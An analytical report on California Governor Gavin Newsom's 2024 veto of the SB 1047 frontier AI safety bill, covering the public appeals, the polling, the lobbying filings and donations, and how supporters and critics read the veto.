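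Newsom vetoed AI bills at about the same rate as other bills. He signed 19 of these 24 bills and vetoed five, a veto rate of 21 percent, compared with nearly 16 percent for all 2024 bills. At the overall rate, he would have vetoed about four, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The rate also depends on what counts as an AI bill. Pillsbury reports that the Legislature passed 38 in the session, and five vetoes out of 38 would be 13 percent.

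The type of rule in each bill fits these decisions better than context does. Most of the signed bills punish misuse, require disclosure or order state studies. Four of the five vetoed bills, including SB 1047, would have stopped someone from deploying or testing an AI system under certain conditions; AB 3061 is the exception. Among the signed bills, SB 1120 comes closest to such a restriction, but it lets insurers keep using their software as long as a professional makes the decision.

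Newsom's 2025 veto of AB 1064 fits the same pattern. The bill would have kept companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, away from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. It dealt with a specific use and a vulnerable group. DLA Piper reports that Newsom vetoed it because he thought the prohibition was so broad that it might amount to a ban on children's use of such chatbots.

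This pattern only describes what Newsom did, and it is based on a handful of cases. SB 1047 differed from the signed bills in several ways: it used a compute threshold, addressed catastrophes, demanded more of companies, and had powerful opponents. Any of these differences could explain the veto. The signed bills can't be used to tell which ones mattered, because none of them shared all but one of these features with SB 1047.

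SB 1047 probably differed most from the signed bills in how much opposition it faced. The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 896 by 38 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), and FastDemocracy's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) records 76 votes for it in the 80-member Assembly. SB 1120 first passed the Senate 37–0, and AB 2013 passed both houses unanimously. SB 1047's final votes were 30–9 in the Senate and 48–16 in the Assembly. Newsom risked little by signing bills that almost every legislator supported, whether or not he also wanted them as cover for the veto, as some commentators suspected. His signatures are therefore weak evidence of how he would treat a costly law that large AI companies were fighting.

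## Public appeals to Newsom before the decision

Some senior members of Newsom's own party opposed SB 1047. On 15 August 2024, two weeks before the Legislature's final votes, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to ask him to veto it. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

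The eight wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They thought the bill focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical threats to humanity while largely ignoring "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and deepfakes. They also defended open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to run and modify, and thought it unreasonable to expect a developer to control everything users do with its product. In their view, the bill would create economic risks for California "with very little public safety benefit".

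Some of this criticism was fair, since SB 1047 relied on unfinished federal guidance and often held the original developer responsible for modified copies of its model. But the bill required reasonable care, not complete control, and the Legislature was addressing deepfakes in other bills.

The letter went out of date the same day, when an Assembly committee substantially amended the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, with a copy to Newsom. They welcomed the changes and said they would support the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but they still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They preferred to prevent chemical and biological attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs. They argued that California's rules would do little if Californians could download a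 modified model published in another state.

That argument is somewhat persuasive about people who modify models, but less so about the large developers. SB 1047 would have applied to anyone doing business in California, as The American Prospect pointed out, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving its headquarters.

### Why the intervention was unusual

Members of Congress normally leave state bills to state legislators, and the eight admitted that their letter was "somewhat unusual", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They asked for a veto before the Legislature had passed the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal interference, but they thought states should defer to Congress on AI, because only the federal government could negotiate international rules and because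 careless regulation might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

The bill's supporters replied that Congress had done very little. Wiener said that, apart from banning TikTok, it had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi answered the members of Congress on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, and said he was surprised that a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state.

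Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House and a San Francisco Democrat, issued a statement against the bill on 16 August. She called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as quoted in ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The American Prospect wrote that this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill.

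Politico suggested that Pelosi had a personal motive, since Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi denied this on the radio on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) quotes her as saying that her position had "nothing to do with elections". London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, also publicly opposed the bill, asking for more work with industry and community groups first.

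Newsom had political reasons not to defy these people. He could not run for a third term as governor, and many people expected him to run for president. As a candidate from California, he would want Pelosi's goodwill and money from technology donors, and rivals could blame him if AI companies left the state after he signed the bill. But a veto was also risky, because unions and Hollywood matter in Democratic politics too and many of their members wanted him to sign, so his ambitions alone do not explain the veto.

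A coalition that asked Newsom for a veto on 27 August said it agreed with the letter from eight members of Congress, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Its main complaint was that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Business groups made their own request on 6 September (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). They objected to the full shutdown requirement and the customer checks for computing clusters, and said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The last two charges are hard to reconcile with the bill's reasonable care standard.

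### Appeals to sign the bill

Supporters had begun their appeals earlier. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Newsom and the Legislature's leaders. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" of AI and stressed that the bill had no licensing system. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research behind today's AI models, Stuart Russell co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor. Their reputations made it hard to dismiss the danger as science fiction, though other well-known researchers, such as Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, opposed the bill.

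Elon Musk surprised many people by backing the bill on 26 August. He wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" it. The American Prospect reports that he had recently discussed the bill with Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, advised Musk's company xAI and had helped write the bill. Musk was not trying to please Wiener, whom he had publicly insulted in July. The bill would probably have covered xAI's future models, but it would also have covered those of its larger rivals.

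On 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter supporting it, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so some signatories disagreed with their own employers. The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, but they presumably knew more than most people about how AI developers handle safety. *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees who had spoken out about the company, also supported the bill, partly because it protected whistleblowers.

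Many of the other appeals came from groups with no particular expertise in AI. The National Organization for Women told Newsom that California's safety standards would "change the world". On 17 September ParentsTogether Action (2024) wrote to him "as a parent yourself" and compared AI with social media and gun violence, two dangers that had caught parents off guard. Two days later NAVA (2024), the National Association of Voice Actors, published a joint letter asking him to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013, the bill on training data, which he did sign.

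The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also wrote to Newsom. On 24 September, five days before the veto, more than 120 actors and producers did the same, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. They included J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill. They wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore", as quoted by Government Technology, and reminded Newsom that they had voted for him.

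Newsom had already signed bills that gave performers more control over digital copies of themselves. SB 1047 would not have extended that control, so the actors were not asking for a favour to their own industry. This makes their letter better evidence that they were concerned about catastrophes, but it may also have made the request easier to refuse, since Newsom had already given actors much of what they wanted for themselves.

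The bill's supporters counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on an online forum. These figures are the supporters' own, and organized calls mostly show how well a campaign can mobilize people who already agree with it.

### What the polls asked

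Polls should give a better idea of what the public wanted, but almost all the polls on SB 1047 came from groups with a position on it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several polls, including one in July (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024) and another in early August (*Poll*).

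The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a rival poll by the firm Bold Decision shortly before the Assembly vote. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, gives the results and full questions but does not name a client. Two more polls followed in September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for a national survey and reported the results in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). AIPI wrote the questions for the other poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

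| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What people heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | A description of the safety duties, with no opposing arguments | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Arguments from both sides | 65% | 25% |
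| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for startups and companies leaving, with no supporting arguments | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Wording not given in the press release | 80% (wanted Newsom to sign) | Not given |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Arguments from both sides, including open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

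The wording explains most of the gap between the polls. Bold Decision told people that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay up to tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that some people thought such rules would drive jobs out of California. It did not mention catastrophes, safety tests or any other reason for the bill. In the previous question, it had told them that AI might create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years.

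The Chamber said the question came directly from the bill's language. It had a basis for mentioning a new agency, because the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division when the poll took place. The reference to small startups was misleading, since the bill's cost thresholds would have excluded them. Wiener called the question "over the top" and "manipulative". Fewer than half of the respondents opposed the bill even after this introduction.

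David Binder Research's poll question, by contrast, favored the bill. The firm mentioned biological weapons and power cuts but not costs, then asked about "reasonable safeguards" to prevent such harms, which few people would oppose.

The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball is the most trustworthy of the six, because each side could object to the other's wording. The pollsters told respondents that the bill would create a new state board and let the attorney general sue, that opponents feared it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. After hearing this, 62 percent supported the bill. In a separate question that gave both sides' arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the split narrowed to 48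 and 33 percent. The bill did have public support, but that support was less firm than its sponsors' headlines implied.

The two camps also got different answers on whether the federal government or California should regulate AI. Bold Decision asked which level of government was better, and people chose the federal government by 51 to 25 percent. AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress did not act, and 47 percent said it should take the lead, against 34 percent who wanted only federal rules. The answers are compatible, since many people may prefer a federal law but accept a state one in the meantime.

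After the veto, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who had written about the bill for The American Prospect, argued in The Guardian that support had risen. AIPI's figures rose from 59 percent in July to 65 and then 70 percent in August, but the September poll with Ball found 62 percent. The first two polls had margins of error of about five points, and the September question was different, so the figures are weak evidence of any trend.

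In AIPI's July poll, 52 percent thought Newsom should sign the bill if it passed, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent were unsure. But 47 percent said their state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. Newsom could reasonably have concluded that a veto would poll badly but that most voters would not hold it against him.

### Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce

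Newsom generally does not comment on bills before deciding on them. He made an exception on 17 September at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference held by the software company Salesforce. He spoke on stage with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

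Newsom said he was concerned about the "outsized impact" SB 1047 could have and a possible "chilling effect", particularly on open-source work. Much of what he said was about business. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a "profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He also expressed a "deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said many people shared, including its strongest promoters.

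Newsom returned to several of these themes in his veto message twelve days later. He again contrasted "demonstrable risks" and "actual threats" with the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. He now described the "surgical" bills as addressing "specific, known risks", and turned his earlier talk of responsibility into a promise not to wait for a catastrophe. He again cited California's lead in AI, this time as a reason to take regulation seriously, and mentioned the harm to innovation only briefly.

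Newsom's veto message does not contain the term "open source," although open source was the only specific example of harm he had given at Dreamforce and a major complaint in the letters from Congress. The message also omits the "chilling effect" and the fear of California losing its dominance.

Newsom instead devoted most of the veto message to objections about small models, a false sense of security, deployment context and the lack of a trajectory analysis. None of these appears in the press accounts of his Dreamforce remarks. The small-model objection even conflicts with those remarks, since a law that also covered small models would probably have chilled more open-source work.

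The change does not prove that Newsom hid his real reasons. In mid-September he was speaking informally to a business audience, and journalists quoted only parts of what he said. A veto message goes to the Legislature and has to suggest a better bill. He may also have learned something in the meantime. But if he really thought in mid-September that the bill would damage open-source AI, it is odd that he left this out of the message explaining his veto. A plausible reason is that people, particularly the unions, parents and actors who had asked him to sign, would receive a complaint about safety gaps better than one about costs to industry.

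Some of the new material resembles what opponents had told him publicly. Lofgren and Eshoo had complained about the lack of evidence, and Newsom asked for "empirical evidence and science". The eight members of Congress had written that safety methods were in their infancy, and Newsom wrote that the technology was in its infancy. He called the bill "well-intentioned", as Pelosi had. His point about context is similar to the R Street coalition's complaint about misuse and Ng's statement to KQED that lawmakers should address harmful applications rather than the technology.

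Such similarities do not show whose letter he had in mind. He also rejected one of the main requests from members of Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted California to defer to Washington, but his message left room for a California-only law, so he followed their advice only in part, if at all. He may already have made up his mind, and the letters may mainly have made a veto safer for him by showing that respected Democrats would defend it.

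When Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, he had already received the letters from Congress, the Chamber of Commerce, Bengio's group and the AI companies' employees. The Hollywood letter came a week later and did not change the direction he had signalled.

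## Lobbying and campaign money

Newsom also heard arguments about SB 1047 in private. The Los Angeles Times reported that he stood backstage at Dreamforce while two AI leaders debated whether he should sign it. He told the paper that month that a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are. He may have been half joking, but some people can reach a governor more easily than others, and lobbying and campaign donations can help. California makes part of both public.

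### What the lobbying filings show

Companies and groups that employ lobbyists in California report their spending every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on. The quarter from July to September 2024 included the Legislature's final votes on SB 1047 and Newsom's veto. CalMatters (2024) put total lobbying spending in that quarter at nearly $168 million, a record. It also explained that employers do not have to split their total by bill, so nobody can work out from these filings what the campaign against SB 1047 cost.

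Google, which opposed the bill, reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in the quarter, the largest quarterly sum in a decade. A separate CalMatters (2024) article reports that $9.75 million of this went to two associations that ran advertisements against bills that would have made technology platforms help pay for journalism. That leaves about $950,000 for the rest of Google's lobbying, on more than 30 bills. Wiener said Google's effort against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online. Amazon spent more than $918,000 in the quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, also on many subjects.

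Lobbying firms file their own reports, which show what each client paid them. California Target Book's pages *SB 892* and *SB 1327*, which cover other bills from the session, reproduce many of these reports. The table shows payments for that quarter where the firm listed SB 1047 among its work.

| Client | Payments to outside firms | Other bills in the same reports | Contact with governor's office on SB 1047 |
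|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $214,929 (four firms) | More than 20 | Yes, by one firm |
| Meta | $48,000 | 6 | Not listed |
| Chamber of Progress (technology trade group) | $45,000 | 9 | Not listed |
| Pearson (education company) | $42,000 | 9 | Not listed |
| IBM | $28,000 | 2 | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce | $15,000 | 4 | Not listed |
| Socure (identity verification) | $15,000 | 10 | Not listed |
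| Thomson Reuters | $8,000 | 18 | Not listed |

Together, these eight clients paid about $416,000, and only part of it can have been for SB 1047. The table is a selection, and it does not prove that the clients in it opposed the bill, because most filers name a bill without taking a side. An exception is the California Land Title Association, which wrote "Oppose" next to SB 1047, according to California Target Book's *AB 1008*. Microsoft, Workday and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also listed the bill, as did TechEquity Collaborative, part of a nonprofit that wants stricter rules for technology companies.

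The table omits other opponents. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct*. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade association for firms that invest in startups, wrote to Newsom on 12 September to request a veto (NVCA, 2024).

The records have other gaps. Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $550 million* notes that lobbying firms' reports leave out what companies pay their in-house lobbyists. Companies can also lobby through other groups. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) describes how Google kept quiet about its position on a later privacy bill while paying groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence legislators on its behalf.

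### Contacts with the governor's office

IBM's contact is the best documented. Its lobbying firm's report includes the entry "Office of the Governor, re: SB 1047." IBM had also reported contact with the office about AI legislation in the spring. One of Amazon's lobbying firms listed the governor's office for SB 1047, five other bills and alcohol policy. The firm repeated this entry for October to December, after Newsom had vetoed the bill, so it may have copied the text from its previous report. Meta had paid a firm $48,000 in the first quarter to lobby the Legislature and the governor's office on a long list of bills, including SB 1047.

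None of these entries gives the date, participants or content of any conversation. Politico reported in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that the bill's opponents had hired leading lobbying firms and that some of the firms' principals, whom it did not name, had ties to Newsom. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* named one, saying that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led much of the public campaign against the bill, had hired the "Newsom confidant" Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. Hiring him would have given the firm a good chance of being heard, but the article does not describe any conversation between Kinney and the governor about SB 1047.

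Politico lists Ron Conway, an early investor in Google and Facebook and a longtime supporter of Newsom, among the investors who fought the bill. Transformer says he "reportedly lobbied hard" to kill it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, says he "apparently" lobbied against it. Conway's opposition is well established, but neither Transformer nor Astral Codex Ten reports a particular call to Newsom.

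Industry insiders on both sides lobbied Newsom's office heavily during the weeks he had the bill, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. Wiener, however, told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the Legislature. By contrast, Newsom said in his veto message on that year's self-driving truck bill that he had offered several amendments, which the bill's backers had not accepted. If Wiener is right, Newsom made less effort to find an acceptable version of SB 1047. This suggests that he did not much want such a law, but it does not explain why.

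### Donations to Newsom

The largest documented gifts from technology donors to Newsom's side date from 2021, when California held a recall election on whether to remove him from office. The Washington Examiner's *Netflix CEO is largest donor to Gavin Newsom's recall campaign* (2021) explains that California treated the recall as a ballot initiative, so the usual cap on donations to a candidate did not apply. Reed Hastings, Netflix's co-founder, had given $3 million by 21 May. He had backed one of Newsom's rivals in the 2018 election, and the Los Angeles Times' *Recall gives Netflix's Reed Hastings a chance to mend fences with Newsom* (2021) called the money an "expensive mea culpa".

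KQED's *Newsom Staved Off the Recall* counted at least $3.8 million from other technology figures and companies, including $750,000 from Priscilla Chan, the wife of Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and $500,000 from executives of the delivery company DoorDash and their spouses. Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, gave $400,000. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt gave $100,000 on 4 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gavin Newsom rakes in more Big Tech donations to stave off recall*. Conway gave $200,000 and persuaded 75 others in the industry to denounce the recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *These tech investors are spending big on either side of California recall* (2021).

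Other technology investors donated to the campaign to recall Newsom. The same article lists $248,000 from Dixon and Carol Doll, $140,000 from David and Jacqueline Sacks and $100,000 from Chamath Palihapitiya.

Hastings and the donors in KQED's count gave about $6.8 million, but unions gave more. The *Top Contributors List* from the FPPC, the state's campaign finance regulator, shows that ten union funds gave about $12.6 million to the main committee against the recall. California's federation of labor unions supported SB 1047. If Newsom had based his decision on recall donations, he would have had at least as much reason to sign the bill as to veto it.

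The gifts also came in 2021, three years before SB 1047 existed, so they weren't made to stop this bill, though donors may expect gratitude to last. Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September 2024, four days after the bill reached Newsom. That timing looks more suspicious, but the recipients had no further say over the bill unless the Legislature tried to override a veto.

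### The supporters' money

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, ran print and digital advertisements urging Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes major AI safety bill*. The Chamber of Progress answered with an AI-generated song asking him to veto it.

Neither Pluribus News nor Politico reports who funded the three groups that sponsored the bill or what they spent on it, so the two sides' budgets are hard to compare. Astral Codex Ten says Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest.

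More than 150 organizations and individuals took a position on the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute thought venture capital firms had mobilized a network of AI companies. If he was right, the tally reflects how well opponents were organized more than how many independently opposed the bill.

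### The state budget

California's budget gave Newsom a reason to keep the technology industry happy even without lobbying. The state taxes capital gains, the profit from selling shares and other assets, as ordinary income, so its revenue rises and falls with the price of the technology shares that employees and investors sell. It received an estimated $17.6 billion in capital gains tax in 2023, up from $7.6 billion ten years earlier. Not all of that came from technology, but Politico attributes the state's recent swing from a huge surplus to a deficit partly to the industry's booms and busts.

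Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind "the most pronounced swings in personal income tax revenues". Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto for a similar reason, calling technology the "crown jewel" of the state's economy.

It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have reduced this revenue, since the few developers it covered could not have avoided it just by moving away. But a governor may not want to risk his budget on that prediction. Newsom's administration had also used economic arguments against an earlier bill on self-driving trucks. His business development office told The Lever, in an article published by 404 Media, that it opposed that bill because it wanted to foster innovation and jobs, and that it had met with both sides.

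### Did money decide the veto?

Transformer's article argues that wealthy investors influenced the veto. They opposed the bill, some of them had helped Newsom keep his job, and he might want their money for a presidential campaign. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone planning to run. After the veto, Conway, the investor Garry Tan and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman all praised or thanked the governor. The weaknesses in Newsom's stated reasons also make it more plausible that he had other motives.

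However, donors were divided over the bill, and some had ties to both sides. Conway had supported Wiener as well as Newsom. Transformer says he held stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic, which thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk backed the bill, but his relationship with Newsom had soured by then, so his support probably mattered little to the governor. Newsom's presidential plans were also less pressing than usual in September 2024, because Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate.

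Newsom also signed bills that the industry fought. On 20 September he approved SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children on social media. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, opposed it. The group paid an outside firm $45,000 for lobbying that covered both SB 976 and SB 1047. Nine days after signing SB 976, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the group wanted.

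The oil industry's main trade group spent $10.1 million on lobbying that quarter, second only to Google, but Newsom still signed a law that required refiners to keep more fuel in stock.

These cases show that the biggest spender doesn't always get the decision it wants from the governor. Newsom could still have given way on SB 1047 to a few investors who cared far more about that bill than about children's social media feeds. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, said that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry", but a spokesman would say this whether or not investors had swayed Newsom.

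Lobbying may also have worked by persuasion. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that the governor's office could not predict the bill's effects and might have vetoed it as the safer choice after hearing so many warnings from industry. In that case, lobbyists' access mattered even if Newsom never thought about donations. A governor worried about tax revenue would also have vetoed the bill. The public record does not show which explanation is correct, because each is consistent with a veto.

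Internal documents could show whether Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of donors or for the reasons he gave. The most useful would be the staff's written analysis of the bill, with its recommendation and date, and successive drafts of the veto message. If advisers recommended signing and the governor changed course after a donor called, that would strongly support the donor explanation. A veto recommendation written before the lobbying began, on the grounds Newsom later gave, would be strong evidence against it. Calendars and phone records could show who reached him and when, but only notes or testimony from participants could show what they discussed.

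Reports of gifts made at Newsom's request would also help. When a donor gives $5,000 or more to a charity or public programme at a California official's request, the official must disclose the payment. These payments have no upper limit. A large gift from one of the bill's opponents in the summer of 2024 would be more informative than a recall donation from 2021. The internal documents will be harder to get, because California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence.

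## How supporters, opponents and analysts read the veto

People who wrote about the veto in autumn 2024 did not have the governor's internal documents, so they had to infer his motives from his veto message, his record and what insiders told them. Some thought Newsom had given in to the technology industry. Others thought he had rightly stopped a bad bill, had only delayed a frontier safety law, or wanted California to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies build it. Some people held more than one of these views. Each view also implied something about what Newsom would do in 2025, which is easier to check than a claim about his motives.

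### Surrender to industry

In a statement his office published on the day of the veto, Senator Scott Wiener called it a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". His main concern was that nobody could hold AI companies to their promises to manage risks they admitted were growing, and he said Congress was too paralysed to help. In his summary, Newsom's criticism was that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and he said he would have welcomed such input while he could still amend the bill.

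In his statement on the veto, Wiener welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real. He would need the governor's signature on future bills, and he did not say that the industry had pressured Newsom. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, was blunter and blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) that Newsom had put corporate interests above public safety. It added that SB 1047 was the only bill on his desk that meaningfully addressed catastrophic risks. That is nearly true, since SB 896 only orders the state to study them.

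Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the bill only held the largest companies to their own voluntary commitments, so their furious lobbying against it could only mean that they wanted to be "accountable to no one". Another possible explanation is that a company may intend to keep its promises but not want the attorney general to sue whenever the two disagree about whether it has kept them. Still, Aguirre's point weakens the claim that the safety work itself would have been too burdensome.

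Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, looked for a pattern in Newsom's decisions and listed five bills he vetoed that TechNet had opposed. TechNet is a trade group whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon. The five were SB 1047, two bills on self-driving vehicles and two on privacy. The list is limited evidence of a pattern because it leaves out any bills that the industry opposed and Newsom signed, such as SB 976 on children's social media feeds.

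Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the veto signalled to Silicon Valley that companies there could "cause enormous chaos" and probably wouldn't have to fix the damage. He also thought Wiener's amendments had left the bill mainly symbolic. If he was right about the amendments, the industry gained less from the veto than the other critics supposed.

This reading implied that Newsom would keep blocking serious safety duties for large AI companies in 2025. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought Newsom "obviously has no plan" for a stricter bill that also covered small models. Transformer argued that broader legislation had even less chance of passing. The prediction that Newsom would keep blocking such duties is hard to refute if any law he signs is assumed to have the industry's secret approval. A fairer test is whether he signed a law with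 duties the state could enforce against the largest developers.

### Mowshowitz's line-by-line critique

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed hostile commentary, going through the veto message sentence by sentence. He did not claim to know Newsom's motive, but thought Newsom had feared for the industry, given in to its lobbying or hoped to help his own presidential ambitions. He allowed that Newsom might sincerely have believed the bill would do harm. But he refused to believe that Newsom had found the bill too narrow, given the governor's remarks at Dreamforce.

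A commenter in the online forum discussion *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* objected to summaries of the veto message as "it's too weak" because Newsom had also given reasons involving critical decisions and high-risk settings. The correction is fair for some critics but not for Mowshowitz, who had treated the two arguments separately.

Much of his commentary was about what would happen if California acted on the argument about uses. He expected a growing list of things that businesses must ensure their AI does or never does, often without SB 1047's allowance for reasonable care. Developers of open models would have to comply too, because Californians could download their models. The rules would heavily burden small companies and academics, whom SB 1047 would not have regulated. He also thought the rules would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

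Mowshowitz cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of such a system. The comparison is imperfect because the act also has a compute threshold for general-purpose models. But his worry about paperwork was reasonable, and several opponents of SB 1047 shared it.

One weakness in Mowshowitz's forecast is that he treated Newsom's concern about small models as an excuse but the passage about uses as a guide to future policy. If Newsom chose his reasons for how they would sound, neither is much help in predicting what he would sign next. Mowshowitz did think that an AI accident, a much more capable model or a change of mind among Newsom's advisers might shift Newsom's position.

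Mowshowitz also tried to measure how much the bill would have hurt the industry. On 17 September, the day of Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce, the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent. The share prices of Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta showed no visible reaction that day and no major movement on the Monday after the veto. He concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do substantial damage.

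The test can rule out only a large effect. Suppose investors thought SB 1047 would cut Nvidia's value by 4 percent. When the bill's chances fell by 26 percentage points, the share price should then have risen by about 1 percent (0.26 × 4), which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements. The prices are therefore evidence against the claim that the bill would have crippled AI development, but they provide little evidence about smaller costs or about startups that are not publicly traded.

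Dean Ball had suggested that Newsom probably announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice. Mowshowitz took the timing as a sign that Newsom wanted a quiet veto because the bill was popular. But Newsom was rushing through the session's last bills that weekend, which is a simpler explanation. According to Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill*, he had announced his veto of the self-driving truck bill late on Friday and vetoed another of Wiener's bills, on speed warnings in cars, on Saturday.

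### A sound veto of a flawed bill

The companies that had opposed SB 1047 responded politely. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* quotes Google thanking Newsom for helping California lead in "building responsible AI tools". OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the state on matters such as deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, none of which involved the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called the decision "sensible", according to VentureBeat's *California AI bill veto could allow smaller devs models to flourish*.

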